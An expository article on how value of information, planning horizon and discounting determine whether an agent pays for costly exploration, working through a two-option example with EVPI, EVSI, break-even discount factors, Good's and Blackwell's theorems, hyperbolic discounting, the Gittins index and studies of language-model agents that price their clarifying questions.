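# How the value of information, the planning horizon and discounting decide whether an agent pays for costly exploration

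## The decision to pay for information, and the terms used to describe it

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program. When it lacks a relevant fact, it can act on what it already believes or first give something up to find out. Economists and statisticians analyze this choice using the value of information, which is the increase in expected payoff from being able to choose after learning something, before subtracting what the agent gives up to learn it. Machine learning researchers call the choice the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. In both traditions, an experiment is worthwhile when the better decisions it makes possible are worth more than what the agent gives up to run it. That depends partly on how long the agent will use the answer and whether it looks that far ahead when it chooses.

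A small programming task shows the choice in concrete form. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave a language-model agent a data file and a question about its contents. The agent did not know which character separated the columns, which character marked quotations, or whether to skip a header row. It could write code on its best guess, or it could first run a unit test, a small check that revealed one of these three attributes for certain. Every test multiplied the reward for a correct final answer by a factor below one. The file's name gave a hint, and the likeliest guess about an attribute was right about 67% of the time. If the three attributes are independent, a guess at all of them succeeds about 30% of the time. Suppose each test leaves 90% of the reward intact. An agent that runs all three then keeps 73% of the reward and is sure of the format, which easily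 beats guessing. If each test leaves only 60%, the agent keeps 22% and would do better to guess. (This ignores a further option that the agent had, which was to run the code and learn from the error message.)

### The running example

The agent with the data file uses its answer once, but many experiments give an answer that stays useful. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) presents the simplest form of this problem. An agent chooses between the same two options at every step. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The uncertain option gives 1 per step if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and it is good with probability 0.1. One trial shows without error whether the uncertain option is good or bad, and its type never changes afterwards. Tannira and Bettencourt state the problem in symbols; the figures 0.5 and 0.1 are illustrative.

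Given the agent's current beliefs, the uncertain option has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so trying it once yields on average 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 less than the safe option on that step. The trial fails nine times in ten, in which case the agent gets 0.5 less on that step and then returns to the safe option. If the trial succeeds, the agent gets an extra 0.5 on that step and on every later step.

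### Beliefs, rewards and episodes

The probability of 0.1 is the agent's prior, its belief before the trial. The updated belief, or posterior, can only be 1 or 0 because the trial is conclusive. Most evidence is weaker, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, moves the belief only part of the way towards 1 or 0. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with options that yield 1 at an unknown rate and 0 otherwise. An agent that regards every rate as equally likely expects 0.5 from such an option. It expects two thirds after one success, or one third after one failure.

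In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical score, the reward. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible rewards, each weighted by the probability the agent assigns to it.

Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present beliefs, which in the running example is the safe option. Exploration means taking an action at least partly to learn from the result. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop that suggests products to visitors. The shop exploits when it shows the product with the highest expected profit. It explores when it shows a product that may earn less from this visitor but will help it choose what to show the next. Because the definition depends on the agent's reason for acting, a single observed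 choice does not show whether the agent was exploring or exploiting. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the uncertain option is good with probability 0.6 will try it at once, but this is exploitation because the option looks best on the agent's beliefs.

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to reset. In the online shop, it begins when a customer arrives and ends when the customer checks out. If the shop makes only one suggestion per visit, what it learns from that visit can help only with later customers. A program that maximises profit only within the current episode therefore has no reason to explore, even though its owner does.

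Rewards at different times also need a common scale. The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a payoff for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step from now, 0.81 two steps from now and about 0.35 ten steps from now. The agent maximises the expected value of the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps. When γ is 0, everything after the first term vanishes. Such an agent is myopic: it maximises only the immediate payoff, and in the running example it never tries the uncertain option.

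### What an experiment can cost

The cost in the running example is only the payoff forgone during the trial. Other experiments consume resources. Ding and colleagues point out that every extra step a language-model agent takes adds to the bill for using the model, and it also adds waiting time and a burden on the user. A machine-learning researcher faces the same kind of expense when choosing between a cheap proxy evaluation and a full training run.

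Waiting for an experiment's result can reduce an agent's discounted return even when the experiment carries no penalty. If the agent must idle for 20 steps while it waits, all its later rewards come 20 steps later, and a discount factor of γ = 0.99 reduces their value by about 18%.

Lasting damage is harder to quantify. A failed trial of the uncertain option takes half a point from the agent and changes nothing else, but a robot that steps onto a ledge to find out whether the ledge will hold may fall and be unable to use the answer. It would then lose all the reward it could have collected afterwards, so a longer future increases both the possible loss and the benefit of the experiment.

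Exploration may also harm someone other than the agent. Murphy lists clinical trials among the applications of these methods, and in a trial the patient who receives the worse treatment bears the harm of producing knowledge that later patients use. An agent takes such harm into account only to the extent that its reward does. If the reward omits the harm, the agent ignores it when deciding whether to experiment, however serious it is.

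### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least three quantities, and switching between them within an argument can easily lead to wrong conclusions about exploration.

"Horizon" can mean the number of steps actually left in which the agent can use what it learns. Psychologists vary this number directly in the Horizon Task, which *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes. Participants choose between two machines with unknown payouts. For the first four choices, they are told which machine to pick, so that they see either one outcome from one machine and three from the other, or two from each. They then make either one free choice or six. What they learn from a single free choice has no later use, while what they learn from the first of six can improve the next five. Because the instructed choices are the same in both conditions, a difference in the first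 free choice suggests an effect of the time left.

The objective horizon is how far into the future payoffs count towards what the agent maximises. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses "horizon" in this sense, for the stages over which a designer evaluates performance. The number of stages may be finite, infinite, or indefinite, which means that the task will end but nobody can say in advance when. The objective horizon can be much shorter than the time left. For example, a program may run for a year but maximise only the next hour's reward.

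Lookahead depth is the number of its own future moves and observations an agent considers when it plans. A chess program may care only about the result of the game and still search only a few moves ahead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, isolated the effect of lookahead depth by giving language-model agents questions that required several hops through a network of linked facts. The agents could see the relevant part of the network, so a lack of information could not explain their failures. Agents that chose each hop by its immediate plausibility lost accuracy quickly as the required number of hops grew, while agents that simulated some way ahead lost it more slowly. When the researchers forced a correct first hop, the methods performed equally well, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy came from a short-sighted first choice. The default model, Llama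 3.1 8B, is small and old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems.

All three quantities appear, with different values, in a model by Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*. Two people play a game of trust over ten rounds. In round t, a player values a course of action at

V = Σ γ^(τ−t) · H(τ,t) · E[r_τ]

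where the sum runs over the present and later rounds τ, and E[r_τ] is the expected reward in round τ. The term H is 1 for a round that the player takes into account and 0 for any other. It drops to 0 when the game is over, which represents the time left, and also for any round more than P rounds ahead, which represents lookahead depth. Hula and colleagues set γ to 1, so that all ten rounds count equally in the objective, and gave their simulated players a P of 0, 2 or 7. A player with P = 2 in the first round has ten rounds left and cares about all of them, but reckons with only three. Suppose that a costly probe of the partner's character would pay off in round six. This player will pass it up, even though the probe would have been worthwhile by the player's own standard, while a player with P = 7 will count the benefit. Someone who saw only the refusal could easily mistake it for impatience.

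A gap between an agent's objective and how it plans can also be deliberate. *POMRL* (2022) distinguishes the discount factor an agent plans with from the one its designer uses to evaluate it. When the agent has estimated its model of the world from little data, planning with a lower discount factor can give better results, even when those results are evaluated with the higher one. The best planning horizon gets longer as the data accumulate.

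Usage also varies between papers. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), "planning horizon" means the number of steps a language-model agent plans before it starts to act, which determines when feedback can change the plan. An agent with a long horizon in this sense commits to a plan for longer and may be slower to use what it learns.

### The discount factor as a length of time

Discounting shrinks distant rewards but never cuts them off. To make γ easier to think about, we can convert it into an effective horizon, the rough number of steps that matter to the agent. This is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, so an endless stream of 0.5 per step is worth 5, the same as ten undiscounted steps of the safe option.

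| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold 95% of the total weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.90 |

The effective horizon is a rough measure, since more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it in each row. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it more strictly as the number of steps that contains all but a chosen fraction of the weight. The 95% column uses this definition with a fraction of 5%. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the term differently, for a measure of how much experience an algorithm needs to learn a task.

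Murphy interprets a discount factor of γ as the assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1−γ of ending at the next step, so an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T expects to last about T steps. The expected duration depends on both γ and the length of a step. At a tenth of a second per step, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. Discounting describes the expected time left when the risk of ending is real, but often it isn't. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that γ in reinforcement learning is mostly a setting chosen for computational convenience. An agent may then run far longer than its effective horizon.

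Small changes in γ near 1 can alter how much evidence an agent collects. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans for reward alone with one whose planning also credits it for reducing uncertainty. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically, making about two observations in a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs) and about six in a diagnosis task. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking agent's success rate was 22 percentage points higher in the bandit task and 7 points higher in the diagnosis task. The paper calls both agents effectively myopic at γ = 0.9. This is a looser sense of "myopic" than γ = 0, since both still gathered some evidence, but their effective horizon was too short to cover all the observations they needed. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for every effective horizon some task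 needs a longer one, so no single setting of γ removes the difficulty.

### The order of work

Predicting whether an agent will pay for an experiment starts with the value of the information. The expected value of perfect information sets the upper limit, and the expected value of sample information is the worth of a particular, possibly unreliable, test. Counting the later steps in which the agent will use the answer, and discounting them, gives a break-even discount factor below which the experiment is not worth its cost. The prediction also depends on how the agent plans, since a player like the one with P = 2 will refuse an experiment that is worthwhile by this calculation. Ruin matters too, because an agent that cannot recover from a bad result has no later steps over which to spread the cost. The agent's training is then evidence of which horizon its behaviour is likely to follow. Changing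 the time left, as the Horizon Task does, tests the prediction by showing whether the agent's willingness to explore changes with it.

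## Working out what one experiment is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, turned the value of information into a routine calculation for business decisions. The agent needs a list of the actions open to it, a list of the states the world might be in, a payoff for each action in each state, and a probability for each state. It also needs to know how likely each result of the experiment is in each state. The calculation has four steps:

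1. Find the action with the highest expected payoff on present beliefs, and note that payoff.
2. For each possible result of the experiment, revise the beliefs with Bayes' rule and find the best action on the revised beliefs.
3. Average the expected payoffs of those best actions, weighting each by the probability of the result that leads to it.
4. Subtract the payoff noted in step 1.

In symbols, let p(θ) be the probability of state θ and u(a,θ) the payoff of action a in that state. Acting now is worth

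V₀ = maxₐ Σ_θ p(θ) · u(a,θ)

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) belongs to an ideal experiment that reveals the state for certain:

EVPI = Σ_θ p(θ) · maxₐ u(a,θ) − V₀

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) belongs to a real experiment with possible results z:

EVSI = Σ_z p(z) · maxₐ Σ_θ p(θ|z) · u(a,θ) − V₀

Here p(z) is the probability of result z, and p(θ|z) is the probability of state θ after that result. Since no test can reveal more than the state itself, EVSI never exceeds EVPI. An agent can therefore reject any test that costs more than the EVPI without assessing how informative it is.

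Subtracting the cost of the experiment from its EVSI gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. The subtraction makes sense only if costs and payoffs are measured on the same scale and add together. For a risk-averse agent, the rise in expected utility from an experiment and the most the agent would pay for it are different quantities. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that the two can rank information sources differently when the sources serve different decisions, and that they are guaranteed to agree only if the agent is risk-neutral. The calculations below assume a risk-neutral agent.

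### The running example as a single choice

Suppose the agent will choose only once between the safe option and the uncertain one, and someone offers to tell it first whether the uncertain option is good. On present beliefs the safe option is best, so V₀ = 0.5. An informed agent would take the uncertain option in the one case in ten where it is good, and the safe option otherwise:

EVPI = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.05

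All of this value comes from the case where the option is good, which the agent expects one time in ten and which gains it 0.5. If the option is bad, the agent does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing. The EVPI is therefore also the amount the agent expects to lose by acting now without the information.

The figure depends heavily on the prior. The EVPI would be 0.15 at a prior of 0.3 and would reach its maximum of 0.25 at 0.5, where the two options look equally good. Above 0.5 the agent would take the uncertain option anyway, so the information would only save it from a mistake that becomes less likely as the prior rises, and the EVPI would fall again.

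### A test that is right 80% of the time

Instead of the perfect informant, the agent now has a test that gives the correct answer 80% of the time, for good and bad options alike. A positive result can come from a good option (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08) or a bad one (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), so its probability is 0.26. After a positive result, the probability that the option is good is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. After a negative result, it is about 0.03. Both are below 0.5, so the agent takes the safe option either way and the EVSI is 0.

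This test reduces the agent's uncertainty by about 0.1 bits on average, from an initial 0.47 bits. But the reduction has no instrumental value, meaning value as a means to a better choice, because no result changes the agent's action. With a prior of 0.1, a single test of this kind must be right more than 90% of the time to be worth anything. At 95%, it is worth 0.025.

Two 80% tests can lead the agent to switch when one cannot. If their errors are independent, both come out positive with probability 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.10, and the option is then good with probability 0.64. The agent switches and expects to gain 0.14, so the pair is worth 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.014. Further tests increase this value, as long as the agent switches only when positive results outnumber negative ones by at least two.

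| Number of tests | Positive results needed for a switch | EVSI | Added by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no result is enough | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.034 | 0.005 |

If each test costs 0.004, buying more than twelve can't be worthwhile, because they would cost more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is 0.05. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend finding such a ceiling first, since it is easy to compute and limits the search. Here the best number to order in advance is five, with a net gain of about 0.014.

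The agent can do better still by ordering the tests one at a time. If it plans on two tests, it needs the second only when the first is positive, so it pays for 1.26 tests on average. The pair is then worth buying at any price up to about 0.011 per test, compared with 0.007 if the agent must buy both at once. However, an agent that looks only one test ahead never starts, because the first test on its own is worth nothing.

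Two pieces of information can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Two perfect tests of the same option are worth 0.05 together, the same as one. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), a founding paper of the subject, gives an example in which two pieces of information are worth more together. A company is bidding for a construction contract. Its cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 0.281. Learning its own cost would add 0.010 and learning the rival bid would add 0.281, but learning both would add 0.302, slightly more than the sum. Once the company knows the rival bid, it can use its cost to decide whether the contract is worth winning at that price. A buyer of information therefore has to value all the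 information it might end up with, taken together.

### Why free evidence never hurts an ideal agent

Information never had a negative value in these calculations before its cost was subtracted. The statistician I. J. Good proved that this holds generally in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). If the agent acts now, it must pick one action, and its expected payoff is that action's average payoff over all the results the experiment could have had. If it waits for the result, it can pick a different action for each one or the same action every time, so waiting is at least as good. Waiting is strictly better if some possible result would make another action better than the one the agent would choose now.

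Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note unpublished in his lifetime, proved before Good that free knowledge is valuable in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits the result to both Leonard Savage and Good, and extends it to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making the agent certain of anything.

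The theorem concerns expectations before the result is known, so a particular piece of evidence can still mislead. In the example with two tests, there is a 3.6% chance that both are positive for a bad option. The agent then gives up 0.5 and gets nothing, although it was right to look at the tests.

Good's conclusion also needs several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls it "clearly false" without them. The evidence must be free in every respect, including delay and effort. Gathering it must not change the facts the payoffs depend on. Howard's bidder would break the second condition if its inquiries alerted the rival, who might then lower the bid the company was trying to discover.

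The agent must also expect to use the evidence correctly. Suppose it ignores the prior and reads a positive result from the 80% test as an 80% chance that the option is good. It will switch after every positive result, which happens 26% of the time, and get 0.31 on average instead of 0.5. The free test then lowers its expected payoff by 0.05, so an agent that knows it makes this mistake would do better to refuse the test.

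A more controversial exception involves agents with imprecise beliefs, which hold a range of probabilities where Good's agent has a single number. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to such agents under the existing decision theories for them. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and the probability that it is good is exactly 0.6. Someone tosses a coin of completely unknown bias and offers to say only whether the outcome "matches" the option, meaning heads with a good option or tails with a bad one. A match means the option is almost certainly good if the coin almost always lands heads, but almost certainly bad if it almost always lands tails. Because the agent doesn't know the bias, hearing either "match" or "no match" spreads its probability from 0.6 to the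 whole range from 0 to 1. A cautious agent that judges each action by its worst case would have taken the option before the announcement, expecting 0.6. It can foresee that afterwards it will take the safe 0.5 whatever it hears.

Bradley and Steele note that the result depends on how such an agent handles a series of choices, which is disputed. An agent that could commit in advance to ignoring the announcement would lose nothing. Philosophers also disagree about agents that can be wrong about what their evidence is, and about agents whose attitude to risk does not fit expected utility. Defenders of Good's principle reply that in all the supposed exceptions, learning has a hidden drawback, which should be weighed against the value of the information.

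### Ranking experiments before the decision is known

EVSI depends on the payoffs and the prior, so it ranks experiments for one decision at a time. Sometimes, though, one experiment is better than another for every decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which one experiment is more informative than a second if an agent with the first can do at least as well in any decision problem as an agent with the second. No one could check every possible decision, so Blackwell related this definition to a condition on the experiments alone, that someone with the result of the first could imitate the second by adding random noise.

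For example, anyone with a perfect test can imitate the 80% test by reversing the perfect test's result at random one time in five. An agent could always add this noise, so it can never be worse off with the perfect test. Blackwell proved that an experiment that can imitate another in this way is always more informative. For problems with two states, he also proved the converse, that every more informative experiment can imitate the less informative one. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to more states for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed the restriction on outcomes.

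QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the same ranking through beliefs. A more informative experiment spreads the agent's possible posteriors further apart, but their average always equals the prior. With a prior of 0.1, the perfect test moves the agent's belief to 0 or 1, while the 80% test moves it only to about 0.03 or 0.31.

Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked this way. One such pair is the 80% test and a strict test that never passes a bad option but misses half of the good ones. At a prior of 0.1, the strict test is worth 0.025 and the 80% test is worth nothing. At a prior of 0.5, the 80% test is worth more, at 0.15 against 0.125. A pass on the strict test proves that an option is good, but a fail on the 80% test is stronger evidence that an option is bad. Neither test's results can be simulated from the other's, so the choice between them depends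 on the decision.

When experiments can be ranked, researchers can choose a study design before agreeing on the payoffs. Blackwell considers a researcher who knows how common two characteristics are, say a gene carried by 10% of people and a disease affecting 30%. The researcher wants to know whether the two occur together as often as chance would predict or at one other specified rate, and can draw each person in the sample from the carriers, the non-carriers, the patients or the healthy. Blackwell shows that sampling only from the rarest of these groups, here the carriers, is more informative than any other way of choosing the same number of people.

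### Language-model agents that put a price on their questions

An assistant given a vague request has to decide whether to ask the user for details. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models make this decision by estimating EVSI. The model first assigned probabilities to the things the user might want. It then considered several questions, each with a small set of possible answers, and estimated how likely each answer was and what its beliefs would be after hearing it. The agent asked the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed cost per question, and acted once no question had a positive net value. It looked only one question ahead, like the agent that refuses the first 80% test.

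The researchers tested the method on four tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 conditions for a reward of 10. In the third task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three flights the user would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online from instructions that had details such as size or color removed.

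Dong and colleagues compared their agent with four alternatives. One never asked questions, one asked a fixed number, and one was told to ask when unsure. The fourth asked until its stated confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers tuned for each task and cost.

Two games show why confidence alone is a poor guide to when an agent should stop asking questions. Each question cost 0.05. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca, while an agent with a 90% confidence threshold continued to a seventeenth question and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold agent reached 90% confidence after nine questions and gave a wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was still worth 0.70, because the reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times that for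 a correct animal guess. It kept asking and found the right condition.

Dong and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its largest lead was 1.36 points, with Gemini in the combined animal and medical games at a cost of 0.05, where it scored 5.01 against 3.65. These figures are consistent with a score that adds the results of ten animal games and one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20. But an appendix table lists scores of 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model, games and cost, a lead of only 0.26, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

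The paper describes this as a gain in high-cost settings, but the agent fell behind when questions cost more. At a cost of 0.10, it trailed the best alternative by 0.90 points. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. If its estimates had been accurate, asking only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost should on average have left it no worse off than never asking. The most likely explanation is that it overestimated what its questions were worth. Results outside the games were closer. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.05, the agent scored 0.25 on flights, against 0.22 for the best alternative, and 0.52 in the shopping task, against 0.54 for never asking.

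### How the estimate goes wrong

The calculation is only as good as the beliefs and lists that go into it. An overconfident prior makes the agent undervalue information. If the agent puts the chance of a good option at 0.01 when its evidence supports 0.1, it computes an EVPI of 0.005 and turns down a perfect test that costs 0.02 and is worth 0.05. An agent that is 99% sure the option is good also computes 0.005, and takes the option without testing it. An agent that is completely certain gives every test a value of zero, so it never pays for evidence that could correct it.

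Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that an agent's decision whether to collect a sample must depend critically on its prior, because the agent has no data yet. This is their reply to people who play down the choice of prior because data will eventually overwhelm it. Even a large sample may not do so. Raiffa and Schlaifer compare three priors for an unknown success rate. One treats every rate as equally likely, while the other two concentrate the probability at or near 0 and 1. After 100 trials without a success, these priors give expected rates of roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 260,000.

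An agent that leaves out a hypothesis can value a test too low or too high. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the uncertain option is excellent and pays 10, in addition to the 10% chance that it is good. The safe option is still the best choice without a test, but the EVPI is 0.24. An agent that has considered only "good" and "bad" will compute 0.05 and may refuse a test worth taking. The agent will value its two 80% tests too highly if it overlooks the possibility that they share a fault. If the second test just repeats the first, the probability that the option is good is still only 0.31 after two positives. The agent will believe it is 0.64 and switch to the uncertain option, so a pair of tests that it valued at 0.014 will reduce its expected payoff by 0.05.

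Leaving out an available action can make a test look less valuable than it is, because the agent might have used the result to choose that action. The example could include a third action, a bet against the uncertain option that pays 0.55 if the option is bad and nothing if it is good. On present beliefs the bet is worth 0.495, slightly less than the safe option, so it is easy to overlook. But after a negative result from a single 80% test, the bet is worth 0.535, more than the safe option. Including the bet therefore raises the value of the test from zero to 0.026.

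Such gaps don't show up in the formulas. Raiffa and Schlaifer say that any analysis begins with a "purely intuitive selection" of the courses of action worth considering, and that formal methods can compare only the ones selected. Dong and colleagues largely avoided this difficulty by supplying the lists of animals, conditions and flights. Even then, they found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical conditions, where a wrong answer carried the largest penalty. An assistant with an open-ended request would also have to think of the possibilities itself.

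## Adding the horizon and the discount rate

In the running example, learning whether the uncertain option is good was worth 0.05 for a single choice. If the agent keeps choosing between the same two options, it expects to gain 0.05 at every later step, because it can reuse what it learned. Tannira and Bettencourt call this gain the information dividend, written D. The agent gives up 0.4 in expected payoff, written Δ, only once, on the step when it tries the uncertain option.

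### The break-even rule

The first dividend arrives one step after the trial, so the discounted dividends are together worth

D(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = Dγ/(1−γ)

The trial is worthwhile when this total exceeds Δ. Solving for γ gives

γ > Δ/(Δ + D) = 0.4/0.45 = 8/9, or about 0.889

At γ = 0.9 the dividends are worth 0.45, slightly more than the trial costs. At γ = 0.85 they are worth only 0.28, so the agent should stay with the safe option.

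Without discounting, eight later steps that gain 0.05 each exactly offset the 0.4 lost on the trial, so the trial is worthwhile only if more than eight steps follow it. If the agent discounts and also has a fixed end date, the gains from N later steps are worth Dγ(1−γᴺ)/(1−γ), where D is the gain per step. At γ = 0.9, the trial is worthwhile only if at least 21 steps follow it.

Tannira and Bettencourt describe exploration as an investment. The agent puts in 0.4 and receives 0.05 per step, a return of 12.5% per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent requires a return of about 11% per step, so it explores. With a discount factor of 0.85, it requires about 18%, so it does not explore.

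### Changing the cost, the delay and the life of the answer

The table shows several variations of the running example. In the rows with a total cost of 5, the agent pays 4.6, perhaps for equipment, on top of the payoff it gives up. The last column gives the required γ as an effective horizon, rounded to whole steps.

| Case | Total cost | First improved step | Chance per step that the answer goes out of date | γ must exceed | Effective horizon needed |
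|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.4 | 1st | 0 | 0.889 | 9 |
| Prior of 0.2 | 0.3 | 1st | 0 | 0.750 | 4 |
| Prior of 0.05 | 0.45 | 1st | 0 | 0.947 | 19 |
| Slow answer | 0.4 | 10th | 0 | 0.936 | 16 |
| Short-lived answer | 0.4 | 1st | 1% | 0.898 | 10 |
| Costly trial | 5 | 1st | 0 | 0.9901 | 101 |
| Costly trial, slow answer | 5 | 10th | 0 | 0.9909 | 110 |
| Costly trial, short-lived answer | 5 | 1st | 1% | no γ is high enough | none |

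The prior has a large effect because when an option looks more promising, the agent gives up less reward by trying it and expects a larger gain later.

Delay matters much more for the cheap trial than for the costly one. An agent willing to spend 5 on a trial already looks about 100 steps ahead, so waiting nine more steps for the first benefit requires it to look only about nine steps further. These rows assume that the agent keeps earning the safe payoff while it waits. If it earned nothing during the wait, it would also lose 0.5 on each of those nine steps, and γ would have to exceed about 0.995 for the costly trial to be worthwhile.

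The risk that an answer goes out of date works like extra discounting. If that risk is 1% per step, the agent collects the dividend t steps later only with probability 0.99ᵗ, so it should replace γ with 0.99γ. At γ = 0.99, this reduces the dividends from 4.95 to 2.46. The calculation assumes that the agent notices the change at once and returns to the safe option. If it finds out only by receiving a payoff of 0, it loses about 0.02 more on average.

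The last row shows that exploring can be a bad choice even for an agent that does not discount future rewards, if the answer may expire. With γ = 1 and a 1% chance of expiry at each step, the agent expects to gain only 0.05 × 0.99/0.01 = 4.95 from the answer, so it should not give up 5 to get it.

### The chance of being shut down or replaced

Someone may shut the agent down before it uses what it learned. If this happens with probability h at each step, a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ(1−h)ᵗ, so the agent should replace γ with γ(1−h) in the break-even rule. With γ = 1, it should try the uncertain option only if h is below 1/9, or about 11% per step. For a trial costing 5, the limit is about 1%. With γ = 0.95, the 11% limit falls to about 6%.

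Replacement has the same effect if the successor starts without the answer. If the agent records what it learned and its objective counts the successor's rewards, the answer remains useful, so the agent has no reason to discount it for this risk. Both cases assume that the agent's choice does not change h. An experiment that could end the agent would break this assumption.

Tannira and Bettencourt identify three broad origins of discounting: impatience, the risk of not being there to collect the reward, and changes in the standard used to value it, such as inflation. The rates from different origins add up, so several modest rates together may lead an agent to refuse an experiment. The risk of death alone would produce discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those observed in people and animals. Slow growth in the reward can also look like impatience, which makes it harder to infer γ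 from behavior.

### Plans to experiment that the agent later drops

With a constant γ, delaying a whole experiment by ten steps multiplies its cost and its later benefits by the same factor, γ¹⁰, so an agent's judgment of whether the experiment is worthwhile does not change merely because the date gets closer. Psychologists often describe people and animals with a hyperbolic discount function instead, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt). At k = 0.25, the weight falls by 20% between now and the next step, but by only 7% between the tenth step and the eleventh.

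Suppose a trial costs 0.4 and yields a dividend of 0.05 on each of the next 20 steps. The limit is necessary because hyperbolic weights over an endless future add up to infinity, which would justify any cost. An agent with k = 0.25 values the dividends of an immediate trial at 0.34, so it refuses. If the trial is ten steps away, the agent values the cost at 0.11 and the dividends at 0.17, so it plans to go ahead. It still favors the trial two steps beforehand, but changes its mind one step beforehand. The agent can keep postponing the trial indefinitely, because at every step it prefers a trial ten steps later to no trial at all.

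Tannira and Bettencourt show how hyperbolic discounting can arise when an agent faces a constant hazard, or risk of losing future rewards, but does not know how high it is. If the hazard is high, the agent will probably lose the rewards early, so distant rewards matter mainly if the hazard is low. Averaging over the possible hazards therefore gives a discount rate that declines with delay. Under one distribution of hazards, the discount factor is exactly 1/(1+kt), where k is the average hazard and t is the delay.

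An agent that discounts for this reason should carry out its plan if it learns from its own survival. Ten steps without a loss are evidence that the hazard is low, and Bayes' rule reduces the agent's average estimate of it from 0.25 to about 0.07. The dividends of an immediate trial are then worth 0.61, well above the cost. The agent drops the plan only if it restarts the same discount curve at every step, with k still at 0.25.

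### The Gittins index

The break-even rule takes the safe payoff as given and asks how patient the agent must be. The same calculation can take γ as given and ask how large a safe payoff would leave the agent indifferent to a trial. Let p be the probability that the uncertain option is good and s the safe payoff per step. Trying the option once and then keeping whichever is better is worth

p/(1−γ) + (1−p)γs/(1−γ)

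Taking the safe payoff forever is worth s/(1−γ). The two are equal when

s = p/(1−γ+γp)

Tannira and Bettencourt identify this value as the option's Gittins index. The agent should try the option when the index is higher than the safe payoff. When p = 0.1, the index rises with γ as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Gittins index | Undiscounted steps that give the same index, including the trial |
|---|---|---|
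| 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 8/9 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 100 |

For a myopic agent, the index is the expected payoff of 0.1. For a patient agent it approaches 1, because the agent would give up a lot of payoff now for a one-in-ten chance of a permanent improvement. The last column equals the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so for this conclusive trial the effective horizon is exactly the number of undiscounted steps that would lead to the same decision.

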